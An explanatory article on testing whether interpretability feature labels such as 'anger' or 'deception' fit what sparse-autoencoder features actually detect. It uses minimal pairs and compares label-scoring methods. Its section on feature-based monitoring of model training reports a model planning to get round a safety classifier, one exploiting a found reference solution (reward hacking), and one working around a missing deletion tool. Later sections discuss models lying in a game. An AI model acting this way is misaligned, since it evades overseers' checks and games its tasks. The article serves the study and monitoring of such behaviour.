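# Testing the labels of interpretability features with minimal pairs and matched controls

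## Features, labels and controlled stimuli

Interpretability is the study of how trained neural networks work internally. Much of the work on large language models concerns features. A feature is a direction or unit inside a model, and its activation is a number that researchers can compute at each token (a word or piece of a word) in a text. Researchers give features short descriptions, such as "anger", "deception" or "reasoning", usually after reading the texts on which they are most active. These descriptions, called feature labels, are hypotheses about what the features respond to or represent.

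Psycholinguists, who study experimentally how people produce and understand language, faced a similar difficulty decades earlier. When people recognise one set of words faster than another, the experimenter has to work out which property of the words made the difference, and words differ in many ways at once. The usual remedy is controlled stimuli, texts that the experimenter builds to vary one property while keeping the others the same. Researchers can run these texts through a language model and check whether a feature behaves as expected from its label.

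### From text to features

A language model splits text into tokens and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. In GPT-2 Small, a 2019 OpenAI model that interpretability researchers often use for demonstrations, each vector has 768 numbers and passes through twelve layers. Each layer brings in information from earlier tokens, does further computation and adds the result to the vector. The vectors along the way are the model's activations. The model converts the final vector into a score for every possible next token. Information flows only forwards through the text, so the vector at "furious" in "I am furious" can contain information about "I am" but not about anything that comes later.

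The individual numbers in these vectors seldom have a clean meaning, because each one rises on many unrelated texts. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network that researchers train to get round this. It rewrites an activation vector as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. Call the vector x. The first half of the SAE, the encoder, computes an activation for each feature i:

fᵢ = max(0, wᵢ · x + bᵢ)

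Here wᵢ is a direction and bᵢ an offset, both of which the SAE learns in training. If x does not point far enough along wᵢ, the result is zero and the feature stays silent. The second half, the decoder, then rebuilds the vector from the active features:

x̂ = c + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₙdₙ

Each dᵢ is the decoder direction of one feature, and c is a constant. In the standard design, training minimizes the squared distance between x and x̂ plus a penalty on the sum of the fᵢ. The penalty drives most of the fᵢ to zero at any given token, which is why the method is called sparse. A feature's encoder direction determines when it is active, and its decoder direction determines what it adds to the rebuilt vector. A label may fit one of these directions but not the other. The training objective does not refer to anger, deception or any other concept, and labels are added only after training.

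### How a label comes about

To label a feature, researchers run a large collection of texts through the model and select the ones that activate the feature most strongly. A person or another language model reads these top-activating examples and writes a phrase that seems to describe what they have in common. Many projects then score the phrase by how well someone can use it to predict the feature's activations.

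A typical example on Neuronpedia, a public website that hosts pages on individual features, is feature 1729 of an SAE that Joseph Bloom trained on an early layer of GPT-2 Small. The SAE has 24,576 features, and this one is active at 0.091% of tokens, or about one in 1,100. The next tokens its decoder direction promotes most include "serum", "baseline", "laboratory", "trials" and "mice". GPT-3.5 Turbo labeled the feature "terms related to experimental controls and comparisons in scientific studies", and GPT-4o mini labeled it "references to control groups in scientific studies".

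The two phrases sound alike but lead to different predictions. The sentence "We measured blood pressure at baseline and again after six weeks" has a comparison but no control group. If the feature is active on it, the second label is too narrow, and if it is inactive, the first is too broad. Top-activating examples will often fail to distinguish the labels, since a passage about a clinical trial tends to contain a control group, a comparison and laboratory vocabulary together.

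Keeman (2026), in *AIPsy-Affect*, which introduces a set of texts for testing how models represent emotion, considers a detector that responds to "I am furious". It may have detected anger or only the word "furious". Keeman points out that the text collections most common in this research name the emotion they are meant to convey, so both readings predict the same results. The claim about anger may well be true, but the weaker claim that the model tracks words that name emotions is enough to explain the data.

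Four short texts are enough to pull the readings apart:

| Text | Anger | The word "furious" | If the feature detects anger | If it detects the word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I am furious. | yes | yes | active | active |
| My brother emptied my daughter's college fund. | implied | no | active | silent |
| They ran at a furious pace. | no | yes | silent | active |
| They ran at a steady pace. | no | no | silent | silent |

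Only the middle two rows help distinguish a feature for anger from a feature for angry words. A researcher who compares angry texts full of angry words with calm texts that have none has covered only the first and last rows, however many thousands of texts go into each. The feature might also respond to first-person reports of the speaker's own state, such as "I am furious", in which case it would also be active on "I am hungry". "Angry words" and "first-person reports" are both rival explanations, meaning other labels that predict the same activations on the texts seen so far.

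### What depends on the label

AI companies now use labelled features to check their own models. Anthropic did this while training Claude Mythos Preview, and described the procedure in the model's April 2026 system card, a report on capabilities and risks that a developer publishes with a model. The company started with a list of concepts that included deception, distress and reward hacking, which means scoring well on a task in a way its designers did not intend. An automated pipeline built pairs of contrasting texts and used them to find SAE features corresponding to each concept. Staff added features that had caught their attention in earlier investigations. They then sampled transcripts from training and flagged any in which a feature's highest activation fell in the 99th percentile relative to a calibration set.

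A Claude-based pipeline sorted the flagged transcripts into clusters and discarded those where the feature was active for a harmless reason, for instance because the model was reading about the concept or writing fiction that involved it. People reviewed the most worrying of the rest. Discarding these clusters was sensible, but the need to do so shows how loose the labels were. If a feature is active both when a model deceives and when it reads a spy novel, the label "deception" covers two quite different situations.

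The interpretation of one flagged episode depends on the wording of a feature's label. The task involved deleting files, but a bug had left the model without the deletion tool, so it emptied the files instead. While it considered this, a feature labelled "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing" was active. Anthropic inferred that the model represented the workaround as morally wrong, and worried that training on the episode could teach it to override its own sense of a restriction, with bad effects elsewhere. Alongside the episode, the company shows the feature's top-activating examples and the output tokens it promotes most. If the feature actually responds to any talk of damage that is hard to undo, it would have been just as active, but the episode would look like an ordinary workaround for a missing tool.

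Elsewhere in the card, Anthropic interprets its feature labels more cautiously. Features for policy violation and secrecy were active while the model planned a way around a safety classifier, although its text mentioned neither. Anthropic interpreted them as tracking the fact of circumvention, "but not that it thinks circumvention is wrong". The labels alone could not have settled whether the model thought it was wrong. Anthropic chose the narrower reading because a second method, which puts activations into words, suggested that the model was treating the workaround as legitimate.

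Anthropic's interpretability methods changed during 2026. In February, it listed SAE features among its practical tools in the system card for Claude Opus 4.6. By June, in the card for Claude Mythos 5, it was monitoring training with probes, which are simple detectors that researchers train on activations to pick up one chosen concept. For closer study, it relied mainly on a natural language autoencoder, a network that writes a new description of the activation at a single token. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, from September, also uses this kind of autoencoder.

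The newer tools still describe activations in words, and those descriptions need testing. In June Anthropic warned that the autoencoder's descriptions can contain hallucinations and that it does not treat them as reliable readouts of a model's thoughts. One of its probes, labelled "feeling bored", unexpectedly flagged an episode in which the model exploited a reference solution it had found in a code repository. The probe may have detected something like boredom, or equally something that boredom and taking shortcuts have in common. A fixed label is at least easier to test than a description that changes from token to token, because a researcher can check the same label against many texts.

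### Controlled stimuli

The vocabulary for such tests comes from experiments on people, most of which measure response times. In a lexical decision task, a participant sees a string of letters and presses one key if it is a word and another if it is not. In a naming task, the participant reads a word aloud. In self-paced reading, the participant presses a key to see the next piece of a sentence. The experimenter compares these times between conditions to infer what readers were doing.

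Linguists had minimal pairs before psychologists did. To show that English treats *p* and *b* as distinct sounds, they pointed to words like "pat" and "bat", which differ in that one sound. In an experiment, a minimal pair is two texts that differ in the property under test and in as little else as possible. Stowe and Kaan (2006), in *Developing an Experiment*, a handbook for students of psycholinguistics, begin with a pair that comes close:

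- The hairdresser recognized the grocer and the doctor in the store.
- The hairdresser recognized the grocer and the doctor spotted the plumber.

The sentences are identical up to and including "doctor", and at that point a reader cannot know whether the hairdresser recognised the doctor or whether the doctor is about to do something. The pair is useful because it can help distinguish between two hypotheses that Stowe and Kaan set out. Readers may commit at once to the simpler structure, in which the hairdresser recognised two people, and then "spotted" should surprise them and slow them down. Or they may wait for more information, and then neither continuation should be harder than the other.

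This pair also contains a confound, a property that varies together with the one under test and could produce the result alone. "Spotted" is longer and rarer than "in", and readers tend to spend more time on long, rare words whatever the syntax. A tighter pair would use the second sentence in both versions, with a comma after "grocer" in only one. The comma signals that a new clause may be coming, and the experimenter can then compare reading times for "spotted" with and without the comma.

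Sometimes no minimal pair exists. An experimenter testing whether people recognise emotion words faster than neutral ones cannot remove the emotion from "anger" and leave the rest of the word unchanged. The experimenter can instead use a matched control, a text or set of texts that lacks the property but is equal to the test texts on other measured properties. For "anger", this might be a neutral five-letter word that appears about as often in print. Matched controls are weaker than minimal pairs in one respect, because they are matched only on properties someone has measured, while the two versions of a sentence in a minimal pair share nearly all their words and so agree even on properties nobody has thought of.

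An item is one unit of test material, treated as a sample from the language. The hairdresser frame, with both its endings, is one item. Readers might stumble over it because of something odd about that particular sentence, so experimenters write many frames with different nouns and verbs and test whether the effect holds across them. This requires statistics suited to generalizing across items.

These habits developed piecemeal. By the 1950s psychologists knew that people recognise common words more readily than rare ones, so they began matching words for frequency. The list of properties to match later grew so long that Cutler (1981), in the subtitle of *Making up materials is a confounded nuisance*, asked whether anyone would still be able to run psycholinguistic experiments in 1990. Each newly discovered factor has to be controlled, which leaves fewer words that qualify. Lewis and Vladeanu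 (2006), who recall her warning, found that the range of factors was still growing a quarter of a century later. By then almost every study took account of frequency and length, but only some considered other factors, such as the age at which people learn a word or the number of similar words it has.

Word frequency itself proved to be a doubtful control. *Contextual Diversity, Not Word Frequency, Determines Word-Naming and Lexical Decision Times*, also from 2006, separates how often a word occurs from the number of different contexts in which it occurs. The two normally rise together. In three sets of naming data and three of lexical decision data, the effect of frequency disappeared once the analysis controlled for the number of contexts, but the effect of the number of contexts remained after controlling for frequency. An experimenter who matched words on frequency could therefore still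 have failed to control for the number of contexts, which was the property that mattered.

### What changes when the subject is a model

A language model is in several ways an easier subject than a person. Stowe and Kaan give advice on both constructing and presenting materials, and the advice on presentation is largely about keeping human participants' memory and expectations from affecting the results. People who have read one version of a sentence remember it when they read the next, so experimenters spread the versions over separate lists. They also add unrelated filler sentences to disguise the purpose of the study, and they shuffle the order.

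These problems do not arise with a model, as long as each text is entered separately. The model's weights do not change between texts, so earlier texts cannot affect its response through fatigue or by revealing what the experimenter wants. The same text gives the same activation every time, apart from small rounding differences in the hardware, so there is no noise to average out over repeated trials. There is also no practical limit on the number of texts. A researcher can generate thousands of candidate sentences and keep the few that match on a dozen properties, which removes much of the difficulty Cutler complained of. The researcher can also change a feature's value directly and observe the output, which no reading experiment allows.

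The advice on constructing stimuli still applies, because length, frequency and plausibility vary along with the property under test whether a person or a machine reads the texts. If a feature detects the word "furious", it will be active on every one of a million angry texts that contain the word, so a larger sample only makes the wrong label, "anger", look better supported.

Testing models also introduces confounds that don't arise with human readers. A rare word may be split into three tokens while a common word of the same length is a single token, which gives a feature more positions where it could be active in the rare word. Sample size is also counted differently. A psychologist who tests forty people can generalize to other readers to some extent, but one SAE on one model is equivalent to a single participant. However many items the test uses, a label that passes is supported only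 for that SAE and model until someone repeats the test on others.

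## What the usual label scores test, and what they miss

Labeling a whole dictionary of features produces far more labels than anyone can check by hand, so a language model usually checks them. This model, the scorer, receives a label and some texts and predicts where the feature is active. The better its predictions, the higher the label's score. Four such scores are common, and they differ in which texts the scorer sees and what it has to predict.

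### How the four scores work

Simulation is the oldest. OpenAI researchers introduced it in 2023 to score labels for neurons, the individual units inside a model, in GPT-2 XL. The scorer estimates the activation at every token of every test text. The score is the Pearson correlation between these estimates and the true activations:

r = Σ (aₜ − ā)(sₜ − s̄) / √[Σ (aₜ − ā)² · Σ (sₜ − s̄)²]

Here aₜ is the true activation at token t, sₜ is the estimate, and ā and s̄ are their averages over all tokens. A score of 1 means that the estimates rise with the activations in an exact linear relation, and 0 means that there is no linear relation. Most features are inactive on almost all text, so a small random sample might contain no activations. OpenAI's test sets therefore combine the texts on which the neuron is most active with texts drawn at random, a method called top-and-random sampling.

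In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024) introduced detection and fuzzing as alternatives that take less compute. They reason that because an SAE feature is usually inactive, a good label should above all distinguish the texts that activate it from those that don't. In detection, the scorer reads a list of short texts and picks the ones that should activate the feature. In fuzzing, some tokens in each text are marked, and the scorer judges whether they fit the label. The marked tokens activate the feature in only some of the texts.

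Paulo and colleagues recommend using both fuzzing and detection, because a label can name the right tokens and still leave out the context. Suppose a feature is active on "the" only in legal contracts, and its label is "the word 'the'". The scorer will accept the correctly marked tokens in a fuzzing test, but in a detection test it will pick nearly every text, since nearly all of them contain the word.

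Purity is high if the texts that express the labelled concept activate the feature most strongly. The scorer rates each text 0, 1 or 2 for how clearly it expresses the concept, and the researchers discard the doubtful 1s. They then rank the remaining texts by the feature's activation and compute the average precision. For each text that has the concept, they take the share of texts down to that rank that also have it, and they average these shares.

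Scores with the same name can come from different procedures. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (van der Ben, Roch and colleagues, 2026) compares all four scores and includes the full prompts. Its simulation prompt has the model give one number per text, whereas OpenAI's original method needs one per token. A label that is right about topics but vague about tokens could do well on the per-text version and badly on the per-token one.

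### What a good score is worth

These scores became standard because they are cheap enough to use on every feature. Paulo and colleagues put the cost of labeling a million features at $200. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) estimates that the Paulo group's system, which combines detection with open-source models, cut the cost of scoring about 150-fold compared with simulation. No experimenter could write controlled sentences for a million features, so researchers need an automatic score to choose which labels to examine more closely.

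The scores also depend on what the label says. In *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, Chen (2026) ran simulation on 49 features of a GPT-2 Small SAE, using passages cut from web text at random positions. Given the features' own labels, a commercial model called Jev reached an average correlation of 0.331, compared with 0.013 when the labels were shuffled among the features. Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, scored 0.194 with the real labels and 0.019 with shuffled ones.

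So a label that clearly beats a shuffled one is related to its feature. This is a weak test for the labels that matter in practice, because a wrong label is usually still related to its feature. For example, if a feature responds only to the word "furious", the label "anger" is wrong but would easily beat a shuffled label.

### A worked example

Suppose a feature labeled "anger" is active only on the word "furious". The corpus has 100,000 texts, of which 2,000 convey anger. The word "furious" appears in 1,000 of the angry texts and in no others. The feature is then active on 1,000 texts and inactive on 99,000.

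For a detection test, a researcher draws 100 texts from the active group and 100 at random from the silent group. The scorer recognises anger perfectly, so it correctly picks all 100 active texts. About 1% of the silent texts convey anger using other words, so the sample will contain roughly one, which the scorer also picks. That is one mistake in 200 texts, so the label "anger" scores 99.5%.

But the feature misses half of the angry texts in the corpus. The correct label, "the word 'furious'", would score 100%, and a difference of half a percentage point could easily come from the scorer misreading a text.

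The score depends almost entirely on which silent texts the researcher uses. If all 100 were angry texts without the word, the scorer would get them all wrong and the score would fall to 50%. Each score is correct for its own mixture of texts. The higher one is useful for picking out the feature's activations from ordinary text, while the lower one is closer to what matters for using the feature to detect anger.

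### An audit of high-scoring labels

Real labels with high scores have the same problem. GPT-4 had written labels for about 300,000 neurons in GPT-2 XL. Only some 1,700 of these labels had a simulation score of 0.8 or more, the level at which OpenAI considered a label to explain most of a neuron's strongest activity. In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) audited a random sample of 300 of these high-scoring labels.

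The researchers built two sets of sentences for each neuron. For the first set, GPT-3.5 listed 20 words or phrases that fit the label and put each into a sentence. For the second, the researchers searched a large corpus for phrases that activated the neuron, and GPT-3.5 judged whether each phrase fit the label. They checked the sentences by hand, found more than 95% valid and removed the rest.

On average, a neuron was active on 64% of the phrases that fit its label, and only 50% of the phrases that activated it fit the label. One neuron labelled "days of the week" was active on "Wednesday" but not on "Thursday", and was also active in a sentence about Philadelphia and the Declaration of Independence. Another, supposedly for colour words, was active on "violet" and "pink" but not on "magenta", and was also active in a sentence about a woman opening a bakery.

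Huang and colleagues call the 64% precision and the 50% recall. They combine the two in the F1 score, which is their harmonic mean:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The average F1 was 0.56. When they paired labels with neurons at random it was 0.00, so the labels were much better than nothing.

Their paper treats the label as a prediction about the neuron, which makes its error terms easy to misread. A "Type I error" is a text that fits the label but leaves the neuron silent, which is a miss in this report's terms. A "Type II error" is a text that doesn't fit the label but activates the neuron, which is a false alarm. Someone who thinks of the neuron as a detector would also expect precision and recall to be swapped.

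Among these 300 labels, the correlation between F1 and the original simulation score was −0.1, so a higher score did not indicate a better label. However, the sample contains only labels that had scored at least 0.8, and a correlation within such a narrow range tends to be weak even if the score works well over the full range. The result shows that a label scoring 0.95 is no more reliable than one scoring 0.8, but leaves open whether a label scoring 0.8 is better than one scoring 0.2.

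Huang and colleagues explain how a poor label can get a perfect score. Imagine a neuron that is active only on "2000" and has the label "years 2000 and 2001". OpenAI's test used ten texts, five with top activations and five drawn at random. All of the top texts contain "2000", so the label fits them. Only a text containing "2001" could expose the mistake, and it would have to be among the five random ones. If a share p of all texts contain "2001", the chance of this is

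1 − (1 − p)⁵ ≈ 5p

If one text in every thousand is such a text, the test has about a 0.5% chance of including at least one. For the "furious" feature, where 1% of silent texts are angry, the chance is about 5%.

The audit probably makes the labels look worse than they are for some purposes, because it counts any activation above zero, whereas the original score gives most weight to strong activations. A neuron that is strongly active on weekdays and faintly active on a hundred other things would do badly in the audit, even though "days of the week" describes its strongest activity well. Whether faint activations matter depends on how people use the label. The paper also examines whether the neurons influence the model's output, which is separate from what activates them.

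### Sanity checks for the scores

Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, tested the scoring formulas themselves. They started with units in vision and language models and a list showing which inputs have the concept that best describes each unit. In the missing-labels check, they deleted a random half of the entries marked "yes", so that the concept became too narrow. In the extra-labels check, they marked random further inputs "yes" until the number had doubled, which made the concept too broad. A sound formula should give a lower score in both cases. They counted how often the score fell noticeably, and required more than 90% for a pass:

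| Scoring formula | Fell when the concept was too narrow | Fell when the concept was too broad |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation over all inputs | 99.4% | 99.9% |
| Correlation, top-and-random sampling | 87.8% | 60.3% |
| F1 | 93.7% | 99.8% |
| Area under the ROC curve | 95.0% | 59.2% |
| Accuracy | 23.8% | 70.4% |
| Share of active inputs that fit the label | 98.7% | 0.0% |

The area under the ROC curve, or AUROC, is the probability that the scorer ranks a randomly chosen active text above a randomly chosen inactive one. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance. Van der Ben and colleagues use AUROC for both detection and fuzzing.

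Most of the failures come from rare concepts. The extra-labels check imitates cases like the label "anger" for the "furious" feature, where the label covers twice as many texts as the feature. In the corpus of 100,000 texts, this label is wrong on 1,000 of them, so its accuracy is 99%. Its precision is 0.5 and its recall is 1, which gives an F1 of 0.67. Accuracy hides the mistake because the 98,000 texts with neither anger nor the feature count as correct. Oikarinen and colleagues found that when a concept was present in more than 10% of inputs, every formula except the one in the last row of the table could detect labels that were too broad.

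Correlation passes when the inputs are an ordinary sample but fails with top-and-random sampling. Oikarinen and colleagues say this is why Huang's 300 labels could have high simulation scores but a low F1. They also tested units whose true concept they knew, measuring how well each formula ranked correct labels above incorrect ones. Correlation scored 0.88 with ordinary sampling and 0.66 with top-and-random sampling, where 1 is perfect.

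The formula in the last row ignores every text that doesn't activate the feature, so it never penalises a label for being too broad. "Text in English" would score perfectly for a great many features. Anyone who judges a label only by whether it fits a feature's top-activating examples is using this formula. *ScopeSAE* (2026) still does this, giving GPT-4o only those texts and having it write a description and score the feature's interpretability. The paper validated GPT-4o's judgements against those of human annotators. Good agreement would suggest that GPT-4o reads those texts as people do, but neither can notice angry texts that don't activate the feature if they aren't shown any.

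Oikarinen and colleagues also point out that when a language model writes test texts to fit a label, the texts cover only part of what the label covers. Tests that rely on such texts alone favour labels that are too narrow. If GPT-3.5 illustrates "anger" with 20 sentences that all contain "furious", the "furious" feature will pass. Huang and colleagues partly made up for this by adding texts found through the neuron's own activations, but those texts can reveal only false alarms, so the misses the team found depend on how varied GPT-3.5's examples were.

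### Random negatives and harder ones

If the silent texts are too easy, they can be replaced with harder ones. Delisle and Tan (2026) report how much difference this makes in an appendix to *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*. They trained SAEs on eight models, from GPT-2 to Gemma 2 9B, and took 100 random features from each. One language model wrote a label for each feature from its activating texts, and another used only the label to judge whether the feature would be active on new texts. Qwen2.5 32B and Mistral Small 24B took turns in the two roles.

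Each test had up to 50 activating texts and 50 silent ones. In one version the silent texts were random. In the other they were texts on which the feature was silent but a similar feature was active, where "similar" means that the two have nearly the same decoder direction. These are the AUROC values for some of the models, with Qwen writing the labels and Mistral judging:

| Model | Random silent texts | Harder silent texts |
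|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.753 | 0.677 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 0.812 | 0.700 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.819 | 0.675 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.832 | 0.708 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.833 | 0.675 |

The score fell by between 0.04 and 0.16 for all eight models, whichever model wrote the labels. The labels for Gemma 2 9B looked clearly better than those for GPT-2 with random texts, but the two were level with harder texts. The same happened when Mistral wrote the labels. The larger model's labels were better only at telling a feature's texts from unrelated ones.

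Delisle and Tan chose these harder texts by activation, without consulting the label, so they are not quite hard negatives in the sense used here, which are texts that lack the labelled property but resemble texts that have it. If the label is "anger" and the neighbouring feature is active on "livid", the harder texts will be angry ones, and each counts as a miss. If the neighbour is active on "a furious pace", they may contain no anger. A lower score could come from either kind of text. The averages show that the labels are too imprecise to separate a feature from its neighbours, but not whether a particular label is too broad or wrong.

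Random texts can still reveal a very bad label. Delisle and Tan also scored the 100 features in each SAE whose removal most harmed the model's predictions. For GPT-2, with Qwen writing the labels, these features scored 0.470, slightly worse than guessing. Delisle and Tan trace many such features to a few extremely large values in the activations. The SAE reconstructs these values with an arbitrary set of features that changes from one training run to the next. When they trained the SAE without the direction responsible for these values, its top 100 features scored 0.727. On Llama 3.1 8B, however, the same change lowered the top features' score from 0.835 to 0.742.

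### Cues in the test items

Even with well-chosen texts, the way a researcher prepares them can reveal the answer. Chen examined stored fuzzing runs on Neuronpedia for 500 features of a GPT-2 Small SAE. In the active texts, the software marks every token whose activation is at least 0.3 times the highest activation in that text. In the silent texts, it marks a fixed number of tokens, set to the average number of active tokens per active text, including weakly active ones. As a result, the silent texts have more marks, 3.6 on average compared with 1.9.

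Chen wrote a rule that ignores the label and the words of the text. The rule is given the number of marks that silent texts carry, and it outputs "no" when a text has that many marks and "yes" otherwise. Its balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on active texts and its accuracy on silent ones, was 0.969. Language models given the label and the text scored 0.838. A second rule, which infers the number from the marks, scored 0.902 on 500 further features, against 0.844 for the language models, although the result was inconclusive on a small set of runs for Gemma 2.

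Simulation has a similar problem. Neuronpedia's stored texts for this SAE are 17 tokens long and centred on the peak activation, so in 91.3% of the activating texts the peak is at the ninth token. Someone who always guessed that the peak was at the ninth token would reach a correlation of 0.732 without seeing a label.

These confounds matter less if the scorers do not exploit them, and Chen's evidence on whether they do is mixed. Neither of the two language models that produced the stored fuzzing scores was less likely to accept an active text because it had the number of marks typical of silent ones. But Gemini 2.0 Flash accepted active texts 24 percentage points less often when the central token was unmarked, while Llama 3.1 70B showed no clear difference. These texts may also be harder to judge, which could explain part of the gap. When Chen gave the silent texts the same pattern of marks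 as the active ones, the counting rule's accuracy fell to chance, while that of Llama 3.1 70B changed by only 0.001. Chen could not repeat this test with Gemini 2.0 Flash, which is no longer available. Chen concludes that little can be learned about a label from the level of its score on these data, but that published rankings of features and dictionaries have not been shown to be wrong. The recommended safeguard is to report, next to each score, the best result that a rule can achieve on the same items without the label.

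A simulation score also combines success at predicting which texts activate a neuron with success at predicting which tokens within those texts do. Chen calculated what a predictor would score on OpenAI's top-and-random sets if it knew each text's average activation but nothing about individual tokens. For 400 GPT-2 XL neurons, it would score 0.288, while GPT-4 scored 0.160 using the labels. A label deserves some credit for identifying the right texts, but a single correlation does not show how much of the score comes from doing so. Chen therefore suggests separately reporting the part that comes from predictions within texts.

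### Different corpora, different labels

Every test so far takes its texts from a corpus, and the label can depend on which corpus is used. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, discovered this while looking for meaningful neurons in BERT, a 2018 language model. They ran 624,712 sentences from four collections through the model, picked neurons at random from its final layer, and read the ten sentences in a collection that most activated each neuron.

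For neuron 221, the top sentences from a collection of Quora questions were about the meaning of songs, such as Eric Clapton's "Angel". The top sentences from Wikipedia were about historical events and began with a date. In the top sentences from a sample of novels, characters were taking a document, a business card or a walkie-talkie out of a bag or pocket. Each set suggests a clear label, but the three labels differ.

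The researchers then read sets of ten sentences without knowing whether each set was chosen for a neuron or at random. Both annotators found a pattern in 80% of the neuron sets and 14% of the random sets. Both also found patterns in 82% of the sets chosen for random directions in the model's activation space, which there is no reason to expect to mean anything. Sentences that lie close together in BERT's activation space tend to resemble one another, so the ten most extreme sentences in any direction are likely to share something. A neuron's pattern also changed with the collection, with an average of 2.5 distinct patterns across the four, because each collection occupies its own region of the space.

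Later work suggests that automatic scores do not solve this problem. Chen cites two 2026 studies, by Heap and colleagues and by Korznikov and colleagues, which found that SAEs built on randomly initialised models, or with random feature directions, score close to properly trained ones. The BERT result concerns neurons and whole-sentence vectors, and SAE features may well be more consistent. But a pattern in the top texts from one corpus is weak evidence for any unit's label, and Bolukbasi and colleagues recommend testing on several corpora.

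### Whether the score would come out the same again

Van der Ben and colleagues measured how much a feature's scores change when something that ought not to matter changes. They used SAEs for Pythia 160M and Apertus 8B, a small model and a larger one, and varied four things: the corpus, the random draw of activating texts, the model that writes the label (the explainer), and the wording of the label. Their measure is the intraclass correlation:

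ICC = σ²(between features) / [σ²(between features) + σ²(within features)]

The variance between features reflects stable differences from one feature to another. The variance within features reflects how much a single feature's score moves from one condition to the next. An ICC close to 1 means that features keep their scores, and van der Ben and colleagues regard anything below 0.5 as poor. Each cell gives Pythia first and Apertus second:

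| What changed | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corpus | 0.03 / 0.16 | 0.15 / 0.41 | 0.08 / 0.02 | 0.12 / 0.11 |
| Draw of texts | −0.02 / −0.05 | 0.18 / 0.07 | 0.35 / 0.16 | −0.01 / −0.08 |
| Explainer | 0.57 / 0.44 | 0.75 / 0.85 | 0.30 / 0.13 | 0.48 / 0.29 |
| Wording | 0.86 / 0.93 | 0.82 / 0.93 | 0.24 / 0.27 | 0.65 / 0.85 |

Detection is the most stable score overall. Fuzzing is unstable in every row, even when only the label's wording changes and its meaning stays the same. The other three scores change little when labels are reworded, but Gemini Flash both reworded the labels and did the scoring, which may have made this test too easy.

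In each of five draws, the researchers took ten texts at random from a feature's 100 most activating ones, and the explainer wrote a new label from them. The score may have changed because the label did. The low values for the draw of texts therefore show that repeating the whole procedure, from texts to label to score, gives different results, but not that one fixed label would score differently each time.

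Differences in content between corpora could also explain some of the low agreement, but not all of it. As van der Ben and colleagues point out, a feature for some pattern in legal English may deserve a high score on legal text and a low one on computer code. But agreement was also poor between the Pile and C4, two collections of general web text. The ten features with the highest simulation scores on each overlapped less than chance would predict.

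Average scores hide these changes. Across the four corpora, the mean detection score on Pythia stayed between 0.655 and 0.688 while the scores of individual features rose and fell. The mean may be enough for comparing two dictionaries, although the researchers found that differences between SAE designs explained less of the variation in scores than choices in the scoring procedure did. But someone who monitors a model with a single feature labelled "deception" depends on that feature's own score, which is less stable than the mean.

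Van der Ben and colleagues state that they study reliability, not validity. A score is reliable if repeating the test gives the same result, and valid if it measures what it should. The "furious" feature shows that a score can be highly reliable without being valid. With the label "anger", it would score about 99.5% on every draw of random texts, even though that label is wrong.

They propose that researchers repeat the scoring with several draws before interpreting a result, and treat it with caution if the ICC is below 0.5 or if the top features overlap less than twice as much as chance predicts. They also offer a minimum checklist for papers that report label scores:

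- the corpus, with its size and type of text
- the number of activating texts and how the researchers selected them
- the number of independent draws
- the name and version of the explainer
- at least one measure of stability

The list omits the scorer, which was the same model throughout their experiments, and the silent texts, which their detection test chose at random, ten per feature. A paper could report every item on the list without showing whether the scorer had to distinguish angry texts containing "furious" from gardening advice or from angry texts without that word.

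## From a label to a set of minimal pairs

A wrong label can score well on texts from a corpus because the corpus contains few texts that would reveal the error. A researcher can write those texts directly. Most of the work comes before the model runs. The researcher states the label as a falsifiable claim, lists other explanations that fit the same top-activating examples, and writes texts for which the label and each rival explanation predict different activations. The researcher then decides where to read the activation and which result would count against the label.

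### Stating the claim

The word "lying" does not by itself determine which texts should activate a feature. *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2008) gives the traditional definition, on which people lie when they make a statement to someone else that they believe to be false, intending the other person to believe it. The statement need not be false. By this definition, the prisoner in Sartre's story *The Wall* lies when he tells his interrogators that a comrade is hiding in the cemetery. He believes the comrade is elsewhere, but the comrade happens to be there.

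Deception also covers more than lying. In another of the encyclopedia's examples, John asks his girlfriend Mary whether she has seen her former boyfriend Valentino this week. She had a date with Valentino the night before, but she answers, truthfully, that he has been ill for two weeks. Her answer should activate a feature for deception but not a feature for lying.

Ordinary usage is less strict about the prisoner's case. In *Lying, Fast and Slow*, Turri and Turri gave people pairs of stories. In one pair, Samantha thinks that a colleague is on a coffee break but tells the boss that he is meeting a client. He is on his break in one version and meeting a client in the other. People judged such statements to be lies 90% of the time when they were false and 59% of the time when they were true. When other participants had at least thirty seconds to reflect, the figures were 94% and 58%. In Coleman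 and Kay's 1981 study, as quoted on the English-language history blog hellog (2016), the speaker's belief ranked as the most important element of a lie, the intention to deceive second and actual falsity last.

A feature that does not activate on the prisoner's statement has therefore missed a lie under one definition and behaved correctly under another. Unless the researcher picks a definition beforehand, they can make either outcome fit the label.

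The claim also has to specify which texts it covers, and in particular whose lies count. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) is about lies that a model itself tells, which it defines as false statements that the model believes to be false. Under this definition, a model fine-tuned to claim that the sky is green is lying only if it still believes otherwise. A feature might instead respond to lies told by characters in a story. Or, as *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) suggests, it might distinguish true statements from false ones whether or not the model produced them.

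Whether a label has failed can depend on this choice. In *The Secret Agenda*, DeLeeuw, Sharma and colleagues (2025) had models play a game in which lying about their secret role helped them win. Features labelled "deception and betrayal" and "deception and manipulation" were inactive during most of the lies, and only a feature labelled "secrecy in interactions" was reliably active. This inactivity counts against the deception labels if they are claims about the model's own conduct, but not if they are claims about texts that describe deception, because a player who falsely says "I am a Snail" isn't describing deception. DeLeeuw and colleagues call their findings preliminary.

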